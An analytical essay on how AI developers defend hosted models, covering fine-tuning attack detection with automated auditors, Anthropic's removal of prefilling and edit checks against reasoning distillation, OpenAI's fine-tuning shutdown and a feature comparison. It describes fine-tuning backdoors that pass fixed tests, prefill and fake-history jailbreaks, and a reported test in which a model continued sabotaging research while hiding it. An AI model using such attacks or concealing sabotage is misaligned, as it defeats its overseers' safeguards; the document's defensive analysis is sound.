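A developer that runs the training can add its own examples of refusals to every customer's file. This protects the model without detecting harmful data, so the developer doesn't reject honest customers by mistake. It also helps customers whose harmless data would otherwise weaken the model's refusals.

Adding 100 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $3.75 over three epochs at OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4o training price of $25 per million tokens. The developer could absorb that cost or pass it on to customers. The main drawback for customers is that the examples may make a model refuse more often than they want, which would be a nuisance for someone building a tool for security specialists or police analysts.

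Adding refusals gives only partial protection. In the 2023 experiments, it made GPT-3.5 Turbo safer, but never as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues mention related approaches, such as removing problematic examples or suppressing unwanted concepts inside the model during training, but they didn't test them.

OpenAI suggests that customers whose models fail the safety test consult its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to see what training data to add. This advice is useful to honest customers, but attackers have no reason to follow it.

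### Tests of the finished model

The standard test of a finished model, which used the same 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used in 2023, caught only 19.4% of the harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate. Testing the finished model should in principle catch any attack, because it doesn't depend on recognising harmful training data. But an attacker can train a model to refuse plain harmful requests as usual and comply only under conditions that the attacker knows, so a fixed list of such requests may never reveal the problem.

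In the tailored test, the auditor reads some of the training examples, works out how the attacker might intend to address the model, and adapts the 330 requests to match. This raised the detection rate to 47.7%. The rate was still 45.3% with no false alarms, one of the more promising results in the study. A developer can run this test because it has both the training data and the model, whereas an outside tester usually has only the model.

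When a model fails a test after training, someone still has to pay for the training. Azure doesn't charge customers whose models fail, but OpenAI customers have reported being charged. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer wrote that a $500 job had failed for "harassment" although the data only taught the model a specialised programming language.

Results can also change for reasons unrelated to the customer. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, but this time the model failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. A borderline model may also pass one test and fail the next by chance, since models sample their answers at random.

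### Automated auditors

With all its tools, the auditor combined these methods and caught 56.2% of the harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is nearly three times the detection rate of the standard test, but an attacker would still get through almost half the time. The auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time and could often explain how the attack worked.

The 1% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it represents a single false alarm in 100 audits of legitimate models. Allowing that one false alarm raised the auditor's detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. With a slightly different set of tools, the detection rate was only 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 59.5% at a 5% rate. The 100 audits also covered only five models, too few to represent the variety of customers' data. A developer would need to test the auditor on thousands of ordinary fine-tuning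 jobs to know how many it would wrongly block.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified because the models had become less safe. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, and training on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals. These alarms were still errors if the auditor's task was to identify attackers. A developer could offer honest customers a safer version of their model and investigate suspicious customers.

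In one experiment, ten auditors examined each model separately, using only the training data and conversations with the model. A lead auditor then read their conclusions and investigated further. Together they caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. If one auditor fixates on an odd example, the lead auditor can check whether the others saw the same problem.

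Each of these simple audits took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. But they caught only 20.3% of the harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate. Ten audits and a lead auditor would presumably cost somewhat over $10, about a tenth of the price of training. Egler and colleagues give no price for the version with all the tools, which takes longer.

To illustrate these rates, suppose a developer's customers submit 10,000 jobs a month and ten of them are attacks.

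| Auditor | Attacks caught | Honest jobs flagged | Approximate monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One auditor, simple tools | 2 | 100 | $10,000 |
| One auditor, all tools | 5 or 6 | 100 | more than $10,000 |
| Ten auditors and a lead, simple tools | 5 | 0 in the experiment, unknown in practice | more than $100,000 |

With one auditor and all the tools, only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. Automatically blocking every flagged job would therefore mostly punish honest customers, but a small team could review about 105 jobs a month by hand. The auditor's written explanation would speed up the review.

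The value of a detection also depends on what the developer does next. OpenAI and Microsoft both invite customers whose data fails screening to revise it and try again. If an attacker made three attempts and each had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one would go undetected 82% of the time. If the developer closed the account after the first detection, the attacker would need a new identity for each further attempt. An imperfect auditor would therefore work much better if the developer also verified its customers' identities.

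Attackers will also adapt to auditors. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they expected that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Safeguards can also hinder an audit. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to examine some of the material. A developer auditing its own service could lift those safeguards for the auditor. It could also let the auditor inspect the model's internal state, which the researchers couldn't do with OpenAI's models.

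## 2026: Anthropic ends prefilling and limits edits to earlier turns

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the first Claude model that customers could not prefill. If a request to the model ends with a partial answer, the API returns an error instead of continuing the text. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention the change in one sentence and give no reason.

Older models kept the feature, so programs that relied on it broke only when their owners switched to a newer model. Sonnet 4.6 also dropped prefilling later in February, while the small Haiku models accepted prefills until Haiku 5.5 came out in October. Anthropic has also been retiring its older models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June and Opus 4.1 in August, which leaves fewer models that customers can prefill.

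### Two explanations for one change

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that partial-turn prefill had been "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". In *Prompting best practices*, which is for customers, Anthropic didn't mention misuse and wrote that models had become so capable and so good at following instructions that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it".

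The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic may have removed prefilling to prevent misuse and expected customers to hardly miss it because its models had improved. Better models alone don't explain the removal, because Anthropic could have kept prefilling for the minority who still needed it, and the risk of misuse doesn't explain why it waited until 2026.

Anthropic announced the end of prefilling and described the misuse in the next sentence, but it didn't say that the misuse was the reason. It also didn't say whether it had caught customers misusing prefills or had only seen its own testers succeed with them. Neither passage cites a published attack.

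The dates also make a direct response to the research less likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues published their prefilling attack on Claude in April 2024. Nine months later, on 15 January 2025, Anthropic extended prefilling to requests that use tools, which it would probably not have done if the paper had persuaded it to withdraw the feature. Anthropic removed prefilling 22 months after the paper, but only one week after structured outputs, the main replacement, left testing and became a regular part of the API.

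A third possible reason is technical. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides how much to reason before it answers, and Anthropic had never allowed prefilling together with extended thinking. But customers could still use Opus 4.6 without thinking, and Anthropic's own testing system could still prefill it. Anthropic kept that ability because it was somewhat useful for getting the model to describe itself. Opus 4.6 can therefore continue a partial answer, and only the public API prevents it.

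Anthropic dropped several other settings from its 2026 models, including manual limits on thinking and, from Opus 4.7 on, changes to the temperature. The removal of a setting is therefore weak evidence that an attack prompted it. The evidence is stronger for prefilling, because Anthropic raised misuse in a safety document, presumably referring to the misuse that researchers had demonstrated. I think misuse contributed to the decision and structured outputs determined its timing, but Anthropic has confirmed neither.

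### What customers can use instead

Anthropic lists five past uses of prefilling and suggests a replacement for each.

| Past use of prefilling | Anthropic's replacement | Difference for the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forcing a format such as JSON, or a label from a fixed list | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the listed labels | Controls the whole answer instead of its first characters |
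| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt | An introduction may slip through, and the customer's program has to remove it |
| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clearly worded request | Claude decides whether to answer |
| Resuming an interrupted answer | A new message that quotes the end of the interrupted text | The two parts may not join exactly |
| Refreshing instructions in a long conversation | A reminder in the customer's message, from a tool, or in a summary of the conversation | The reminder no longer appears in Claude's own words |

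For the first use, structured outputs work better than prefilling. Suppose a shop wants Claude to sort emails into "billing", "delivery" and "other". With prefilling, the shop's program could start Claude's answer with an opening brace and the word "category", but Claude might invent a fourth category or add a comment at the end. Structured outputs let the shop define a schema, a list of the fields and values it will accept, and the API guarantees an answer that fits.

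The other replacements are instructions, which Claude can fail to follow. A prefill guaranteed only the opening words of a response, because the customer had already written them.

Only the entry on refusals in the customer documentation touches on the safety problem. Customers used prefills to "steer around unnecessary refusals", and Anthropic says Claude is now much better at refusing only when it should. Anthropic's tests partly support this, since Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of excessive refusals among the Claude models it compared. But Anthropic chose the test and defined "excessive". A customer who disagrees with a refusal can now only rephrase the request.

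Anthropic could have kept this use while ending the misuse only by screening the answers or limiting prefilling to customers it trusted.

### Invented answers in the conversation history

Customers can still use full-turn prefill, in which they add complete answers that Claude never gave. An attacker can invent a history in which Claude has already helped with something harmful, then ask it to continue. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

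It also called partial-turn prefill more powerful than an invented conversation history. An invented history makes Claude more likely to agree, but Claude still writes the opening words of its next answer and can refuse there.

Full-turn prefill would be harder to remove, because the API normally relies on customers to send back Claude's earlier answers. Some honest customers also send answers that Claude didn't write, for example to show it what a good answer looks like or to continue a conversation started with another company's model. Anthropic could accept only answers that Claude had generated, but these customers would then need another way to provide the same information.

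### How later models score

Anthropic measures full-turn prefill in an automated audit. One AI model, the auditor, plays the customer and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model grades the conversations. The full-turn prefill measure covers worrying behaviour after the auditor has inserted harmful answers in the tested model's voice. For Opus 4.6, the auditor and the judge were both versions of Opus 4.5 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The audit included about 2,400 investigations of each tested model, based on about 770 written scenarios.

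The auditor could still use partial-turn prefill, but Anthropic told the judge not to count the results as opportunities for real misuse, since customers no longer had the feature. It also told the auditor to use full-turn prefill more often than in earlier audits. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on that measure than Opus 4.5.

The results for later models are mixed:

| Model | Compared with | Result on prefills |
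| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 4.5 | Slightly less vulnerable |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Earlier Claude models | Better at resisting ordinary misuse, but more likely to continue sabotaging research |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Other recent Claude models | Somewhat more vulnerable |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Sonnet 4.6 | Slightly more vulnerable |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, reports a test by an outside tester. The tester put each model partway through a research task in which the AI had already taken small steps to undermine the research. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When the early version continued, its reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus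 4.6, which suggests that it was hiding what it did.

This test measures whether a model that has started to misbehave will continue, which is a different danger from jailbreaks. The testers cautioned that a model in real use would first have to start misbehaving on its own, and they found no case in which Mythos Preview did. Anthropic called the result "a fairly narrow weakness" and reported that the model had become better at resisting prefills on subjects such as weapons.

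Two months later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 was somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. It also continued invented misbehaviour more readily, which the UK AI Security Institute found too. Anthropic didn't consider this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The card includes a review by Mythos Preview, which had access to many of the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that staff had expected some of Mythos 5's regressions as side effects of other improvements, but didn't specify whether vulnerability to prefilling was one of them.

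For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a minor regression on prefills, although the model improved on most other safety measures.

These comparisons hold only within each card. Anthropic revises its scenarios, auditors and grading rules for each generation, so scores from February can't be compared with those from June. The scores are also averages that reflect both how often and how badly a model misbehaves. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

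Still, the results don't show that training is steadily solving the problem. Anthropic also relies on screening. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but classifiers check its inputs and outputs. In a limited test, Fable 5 was generally less vulnerable to misuse than Anthropic's other recent public models.

### Preserved thinking

In September, Anthropic began to restrict changes to earlier turns, but only when the customer also sends back Claude's reasoning. Claude reasons before it answers, and the API returns an encrypted record of that reasoning, called a thinking block. The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning.

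On models with what Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API checks that nothing before a thinking block has changed since Claude produced the block. According to Anthropic's technical guide, *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. The table shows which blocks would pass in a conversation with three questions and three answers, where each answer has its own thinking block.

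| Customer's change | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a fourth question | passes | passes | passes |
| Edits the second question | passes | fails | fails |
| Edits the system prompt | fails | fails | fails |

If a block fails, the API returns an error. Customers can have it drop the failing blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that part of its reasoning.

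Anthropic introduced the check in stages:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accounts that the check covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All |

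The same dates apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. From 14 September, owners of older accounts could have the API report blocks that would have failed the check, eight weeks before Anthropic released the first models that enforced it for everyone.

Legitimate programs also edit earlier turns to replace old messages in long conversations with a summary, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic now offers ways to do each of these without altering earlier turns, such as adding new instructions at the end. Removing a password or other secret from the history takes more work, because the customer must also remove every thinking block after the secret first appeared.

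Dropping blocks can be expensive. If Fable 5.2 has produced 20,000 tokens of reasoning, sending them back costs $0.16 at its standard input price of $8 per million tokens. If the API drops them and the model has to repeat all the work, the new reasoning costs $0.80 at the output price of $40 per million.

Full-turn prefill is still possible because the check protects Claude's reasoning but not the visible text of its answers, and the API accepts conversations without thinking blocks.

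### Distillation as the stated reason

Anthropic gave a much clearer reason for preserved thinking than for the end of prefilling. In its help article *Preserved thinking*, the company wrote that it wanted to protect its models against distillation, which here means training another model on their outputs without permission. It described edits to earlier turns as a "common and publicly documented technique" for obtaining the reasoning that its encryption was supposed to hide.

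Reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it shows each step of a solution. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but a model trained on the reasoning can learn the method. Anthropic wrote that distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It warned that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

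Anthropic had already begun to hide more of Claude's reasoning. In February 2025, Sonnet 3.7 could show customers its extended thinking step by step. From May 2025, the Claude 4 models returned only a summary by default, with the full text encrypted. With Fable 5, in June 2026, Anthropic added classifiers to detect distillation attempts and a refusal category for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning.

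The newest models brought two further limits. Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. This protects private information if a transcript leaks, and it hinders distillers who move their transcripts to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones. Some models also can't read other models' thinking blocks. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from any Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic's measures against distillation include limits on moving reasoning to less capable models with weaker safeguards.

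The design of the check fits Anthropic's stated reason for it. The check blocks the edits that Anthropic says distillers make, and it began with new accounts, where the company saw the highest concentration of such abuse. Anthropic would have had little reason to treat new accounts differently if it had mainly wanted to simplify its API or save computing costs. It mentions savings only as an additional benefit, since the API can reuse more of its earlier work when conversations are unchanged.

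This makes distillation a well-supported explanation, though the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The help article gives no figures for the abuse and doesn't name the publications in which the technique appears. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models, regardless of the effect on safety. The role of published research is less clear than in March 2024, when OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after a private warning from researchers. Anthropic says it was reacting to abuse it had seen, and publication of the technique may have mattered only because it helped the abuse spread.

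### Forced tool use is a separate change

Anthropic also ended forced tool use in Fable 5.1 on the day it introduced preserved thinking. A tool is a function in the customer's program, such as a database search, that Claude can ask the program to run. Customers could previously require Claude to call a particular tool, or to call at least one of the available tools. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, such a request returns an error. Customers can still let Claude decide whether to use tools, or forbid it from using them.

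Forcing a tool call resembles prefilling, since both let the customer dictate how Claude responds. Neither the release notes nor Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives a reason for ending forced tool use, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ended both for the same reason. The second document lists the end of forced tool use separately from preserved thinking.

On Fable 5.1, the check on earlier turns applies by default only to new accounts, while forced tool use fails for everyone. This difference makes it unlikely that blocking forced tool use was simply another measure against distillation.

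A technical conflict with thinking is a more plausible explanation, because a model that must call a tool may have less freedom to reason first. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But it was also always on in Fable 5, and Anthropic didn't list the end of forced tool use among the changes when it released that model in June. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced tool use even though customers can turn off its thinking at the start of an answer. The reason is still unknown, and nothing public connects the change to an attack.

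Anthropic suggests telling Claude in the prompt when to use a tool and turning on strict tool use, which guarantees the format of a call but not that Claude will make one. If they want a guaranteed result, customers who had replaced prefilling with a forced tool call, for example to sort emails into fixed categories, have to change their programs again, this time to use structured outputs.

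## May 2026: OpenAI begins to close self-serve fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, three months after Anthropic released its first model without prefilling, OpenAI announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists planned removals, gives three dates for the closure.

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
| --- | --- |
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
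| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone |

Existing fine-tuned models could keep running until OpenAI shut down their base models. For several older models, the shutdown date was 23 October 2026.

The three dates were unchanged in November, but on 14 October OpenAI had announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. These were the only models customers could still train, so someone who trains one on the last permitted day will be able to use it for eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but doesn't specify whether this includes fine-tuned versions.

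The October announcement also gave customers less notice than OpenAI's policy normally promises, which is at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that customers got three months and no explanation. A week earlier, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) had described a window of roughly ten weeks in which customers could retrain their models on a base that OpenAI still supported.

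### Which models customers could train

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, let a limited group fine-tune GPT-4, and added GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 2024. It added the GPT-4.1 models in 2025. That year it also introduced reinforcement fine-tuning, which let customers train one of its reasoning models for the first time, according to the forum announcement *Fine-tuning updates*.

By August 2026, OpenAI's guide to improving a model's results, *Model optimization*, listed reinforcement fine-tuning and three other methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies good answers. Vision fine-tuning works the same way for prompts that contain images. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other.

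| Model | Methods listed in August 2026 | Shutdown of fine-tuned versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | None | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised, DPO | 23 October 2026 |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Vision | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, DPO | 14 January 2027 |

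The guide may be incomplete, because in July a customer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* listed GPT-4o mini among the models still open to training. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, so it presumably ended with that model in October, about eleven weeks before the official last day for training jobs.

The guide recommends GPT-5.6 for new work with prompts, but it lists no GPT-5 model under any fine-tuning method. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025 and several successors by the time it began to close the service, but the newest models customers could train dated from April 2025. Technical obstacles alone can't explain why OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5, because Microsoft announced in May 2026 that approved customers could use reinforcement fine-tuning on that model.

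### Better prompting as an explanation

OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, but it did in an email to customers. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". OpenAI also wrote that prompting had become "cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety or misuse.

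This was a considerable change of view. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have models customised to their business. Sawers recalls that in 2025 the company was still telling businesses that an ordinary GPT model was like an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one like a tailored suit.

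The claim about instructions is plausible. OpenAI recommended supervised fine-tuning for four uses, two of which were getting a particular format and correcting failures to follow instructions. A model that follows instructions and produces the right format when prompted doesn't need training for either. Structured outputs, which had replaced much of prefilling at Anthropic, also reduce the need to train a model on a format.

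Whether prompting is cheaper depends on the customer. The job-search company Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and shortened its prompts by 80%, which helped it go from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. A newer model would have to cost a fifth as much per token to process the original long prompts for the same money. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for the four models closing in January, costs less per token than any of them, according to Digital Matters. But it reasons by default, which may raise the customer's bill and slow responses. A customer with short prompts or few requests probably saves money by skipping fine-tuning, while one with Indeed's volume may not.

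In August, OpenAI's own guide still listed other advantages of fine-tuning. Customers can train on more examples than fit in a single prompt, and they don't have to send confidential examples with every request. They can also train a small model to do one job well enough to replace a large one. Better instruction-following provides none of these advantages, so it explains why many customers stopped needing fine-tuning but not why OpenAI closed the service to the rest.

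### How much demand was left

OpenAI published no usage figures with the closure. In 2024 it had reported that thousands of organisations had used the service. The rule that took effect in July excluded inactive customers, which suggests that many of these organisations had since stopped using it, because the rule would have had little point if few had.

Microsoft's figures give some idea of the remaining demand. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that "hundreds of customers" had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of these two models. If that means fewer than 1,000 customers and at least two trillion tokens, the average customer used more than two billion. A few customers therefore relied heavily on fine-tuning, and Microsoft thought them worth keeping and extended training on both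 models for existing customers.

Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, sees a similar split. Sawers quotes Voss arguing that a few companies with their own specialists and computers train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, thinks fine-tuning works but has become too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and users. Neither cites usage data, and Sawers's article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for the approach replacing fine-tuning.

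Demand also depended on which models OpenAI let customers fine-tune. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer objected that there had been little freedom to experiment anyway, with only the GPT-4.1 models available for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. By 2026, a customer considering fine-tuning had to compare a fine-tuned model from 2025 with a model several generations newer that wasn't fine-tuned. Many would have chosen the newer model even if they would have liked to fine-tune it. The decline in use is therefore evidence that customers didn't want to fine-tune old models, but much weaker evidence of how many would have paid to fine-tune GPT-5.

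### The cost of running many versions

One customer on the forum wrote in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that "maybe this is a way to save money". Another suspected that OpenAI wanted to save computing power, and expected fine-tuning to return only once the company had more data centres. These are guesses, but they have a sound technical basis.

A server running an ordinary model can process requests from many customers at once, which spreads the cost. A fine-tuned model has different weights and usually only one customer. Suppose a server can handle 50 requests at a time. Fifty customers who each send one request to the same model fill one server, but if each has a separate fine-tuned model, the developer needs 50 nearly idle servers or has to keep loading one model after another. Developers can avoid much of this by storing each customer's changes as a small addition to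 shared weights (a technique called LoRA), but the additions still take up memory and complicate the system. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its fine-tuned models cost to run.

The service also has costs that don't depend on how often customers use their fine-tuned models. OpenAI has to adapt its training software to each new base model, screen the uploaded data, and test every finished model for safety. If few customers use the service, each has to cover a larger share of these costs.

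The schedule only partly fits this explanation. Ending new training jobs stops the number of fine-tuned versions from growing, but OpenAI still had to run the existing ones. The October announcement changed that by moving the shutdown of nearly all of them to within eight days of the last training job. Microsoft's decision to keep training the same models suggests that a company that wanted these customers could bear the costs.

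OpenAI was closing other products at the same time. It announced the end of its video API in March 2026, and in June the end of Agent Builder, reusable prompts and Evals, the tool that many customers would have used to check whether fine-tuning had improved a model. In April, it said it was shutting down a long list of older models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. Fine-tuning tied customers to old models and increased the number of versions in service, so it would have been an obvious candidate for closure on the same grounds.

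### Whether safety played a part

OpenAI had good reason to worry about fine-tuning attacks. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that every fine-tunable model they tested was still vulnerable, and Davies and colleagues argued that no filter that checks examples individually could be enough. The risk also grows with the model's abilities, as the attack on GPT-4 showed in 2023. A developer worried about these attacks might well keep its best models out of the fine-tuning service, then close the service first to customers it doesn't know.

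But other motives would have produced the same pattern. A company winding down any product normally turns away new customers before it cuts off existing ones. The pace is also hard to reconcile with an urgent safety problem, since active customers could keep training models for eight months after the announcement. OpenAI's policy allows it to retire models faster for safety reasons, and it has not invoked that exception for fine-tuning.

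OpenAI didn't describe the three months' notice in October as a use of the exception, though it might look like one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had been on sale for well over a year, and nothing public points to a newly discovered danger in them.

Microsoft sold training on the same OpenAI models and added GPT-5, so the two companies evidently didn't regard fine-tuning as too dangerous to sell at all. But Microsoft limited GPT-4o training to existing customers and GPT-5 training to approved ones. These limits would be consistent with a view that fine-tuning is acceptable for customers a company knows but too risky to offer to anyone who can pay. OpenAI may have held that view too, particularly about GPT-5, but no statement from the company supports this.

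The evidence best supports OpenAI's own account, though OpenAI had helped to reduce demand for fine-tuning by not offering it for newer models. Cost and a wish to simplify its products probably contributed. Nothing published connects the closure to an attack. The case for such a link is considerably weaker than for Anthropic's removal of prefilling, because Anthropic at least described the misuse when it announced that change.

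### How customers reacted and what OpenAI offers instead

The customers who wrote on OpenAI's forum were mostly unhappy. Several had spent a lot of time or money on models that would now stop working, and one planned to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. A customer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters said in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. People with something to lose are more likely to post complaints, so we can't tell from them how many customers had already switched without regret.

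OpenAI's wording added to the confusion. It promised to keep fine-tuned models running until their base models were "deprecated", which the same page defines as the point when OpenAI announces a retirement. By that definition, customers would have lost access as soon as OpenAI gave notice, but OpenAI meant the later shutdown date. Digital Matters also found a sentence from 2023 on the page in which OpenAI assured customers that retiring certain base models would not affect fine-tuned versions. That had once been true. According to the list in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI shut down one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, but models trained on it kept running until October 2026. Customers who remembered this might reasonably have expected similar treatment for GPT-4.1.

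OpenAI now directs these customers to newer models and recommends putting clear instructions, relevant background and a few examples in the prompt. It named a replacement for each fine-tuned model it retired in October, but customers can't fine-tune any of the replacements through the self-serve service. OpenAI will also shut down some of the replacements soon. It recommended GPT-5.4 nano to owners of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models, but will shut it down on 1 April 2027, just over five months after the models it was meant to replace.

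Large customers may still be able to get a model trained on their data. In 2024 OpenAI offered assisted fine-tuning, in which its staff helped with the training, and fully custom models for organisations with very large amounts of data. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning before OpenAI trained a model for it on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material. OpenAI reported that lawyers preferred that model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. The closure notice covers only self-serve fine-tuning and doesn't mention these programmes, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still accepts new customers for them.

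## December 2026: what each developer still offers

A customer who loses fine-tuning at OpenAI or prefilling at Anthropic can still find both features at other companies. The table compares six developers and draws mainly on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's release notes, xAI's *Chat Completions*, Mistral AI's *Changelog* and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*. "None listed" means the developer doesn't document the feature as a setting for chat requests. "Unconfirmed" means the feature's status on current models is unclear.

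| Developer | Newest model covered | Documentation as of (2026) | Fine-tuning | Prefilling | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 25 November | Active existing customers, on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, until 6 January 2027 | None listed | Only with reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow | On "supported" models, which OpenAI doesn't name |
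| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 September | Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon from 2024, now unconfirmed | None since Opus 4.6, except on older Haiku models | None | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undated | Yes | Unconfirmed | On some older models, otherwise unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 "and newer" | 24 October | Unconfirmed | None listed | None | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 16 November | Yes, but unconfirmed for models since July 2024 | Yes, models not named | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
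| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Flash and V4 Pro | 18 November | Unconfirmed | Yes, in beta | Up to 20 per token | None listed |

These entries don't cover OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, or Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5.2. Google's row is the least certain because its evidence on log-probabilities is old and nothing in the row applies to the company's newest models.

### Log-probabilities on reasoning models

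Of the six developers, only DeepSeek clearly returns log-probabilities while a model is reasoning. OpenAI tells customers to remove the log-probabilities setting unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". Customers can apparently keep log-probabilities on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off this way, but not on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason.

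Even with reasoning off, access to log-probabilities has been unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several GPT-5 models in spring 2026. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when developers requested more than one. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while its mini version still failed. These failures were probably unintentional, since OpenAI has separate error messages for settings it doesn't allow. One of those messages reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and OpenAI has given no fuller explanation for the restriction.

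Reasoning does make log-probabilities less informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model sorts a headline by reasoning about it first. In 70% of runs it concludes "Art" and in 30% "Sports", and it then writes its conclusion with 99% probability. The overall chance that it answers "Art" is

`0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.696`

or about 70%. But the log-probability of the answer in a typical run would be −0.01, which corresponds to 99%. A publisher who automatically files everything above 90% would file this headline without checking it.

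This is a good reason to warn customers about log-probabilities, but a company can still provide them. DeepSeek used to withhold them from its reasoning model, according to a copy of its 2025 documentation in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*. By mid-2026, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* no longer listed them as unsupported, and in November the API could return them for every token of both the reasoning and the answer.

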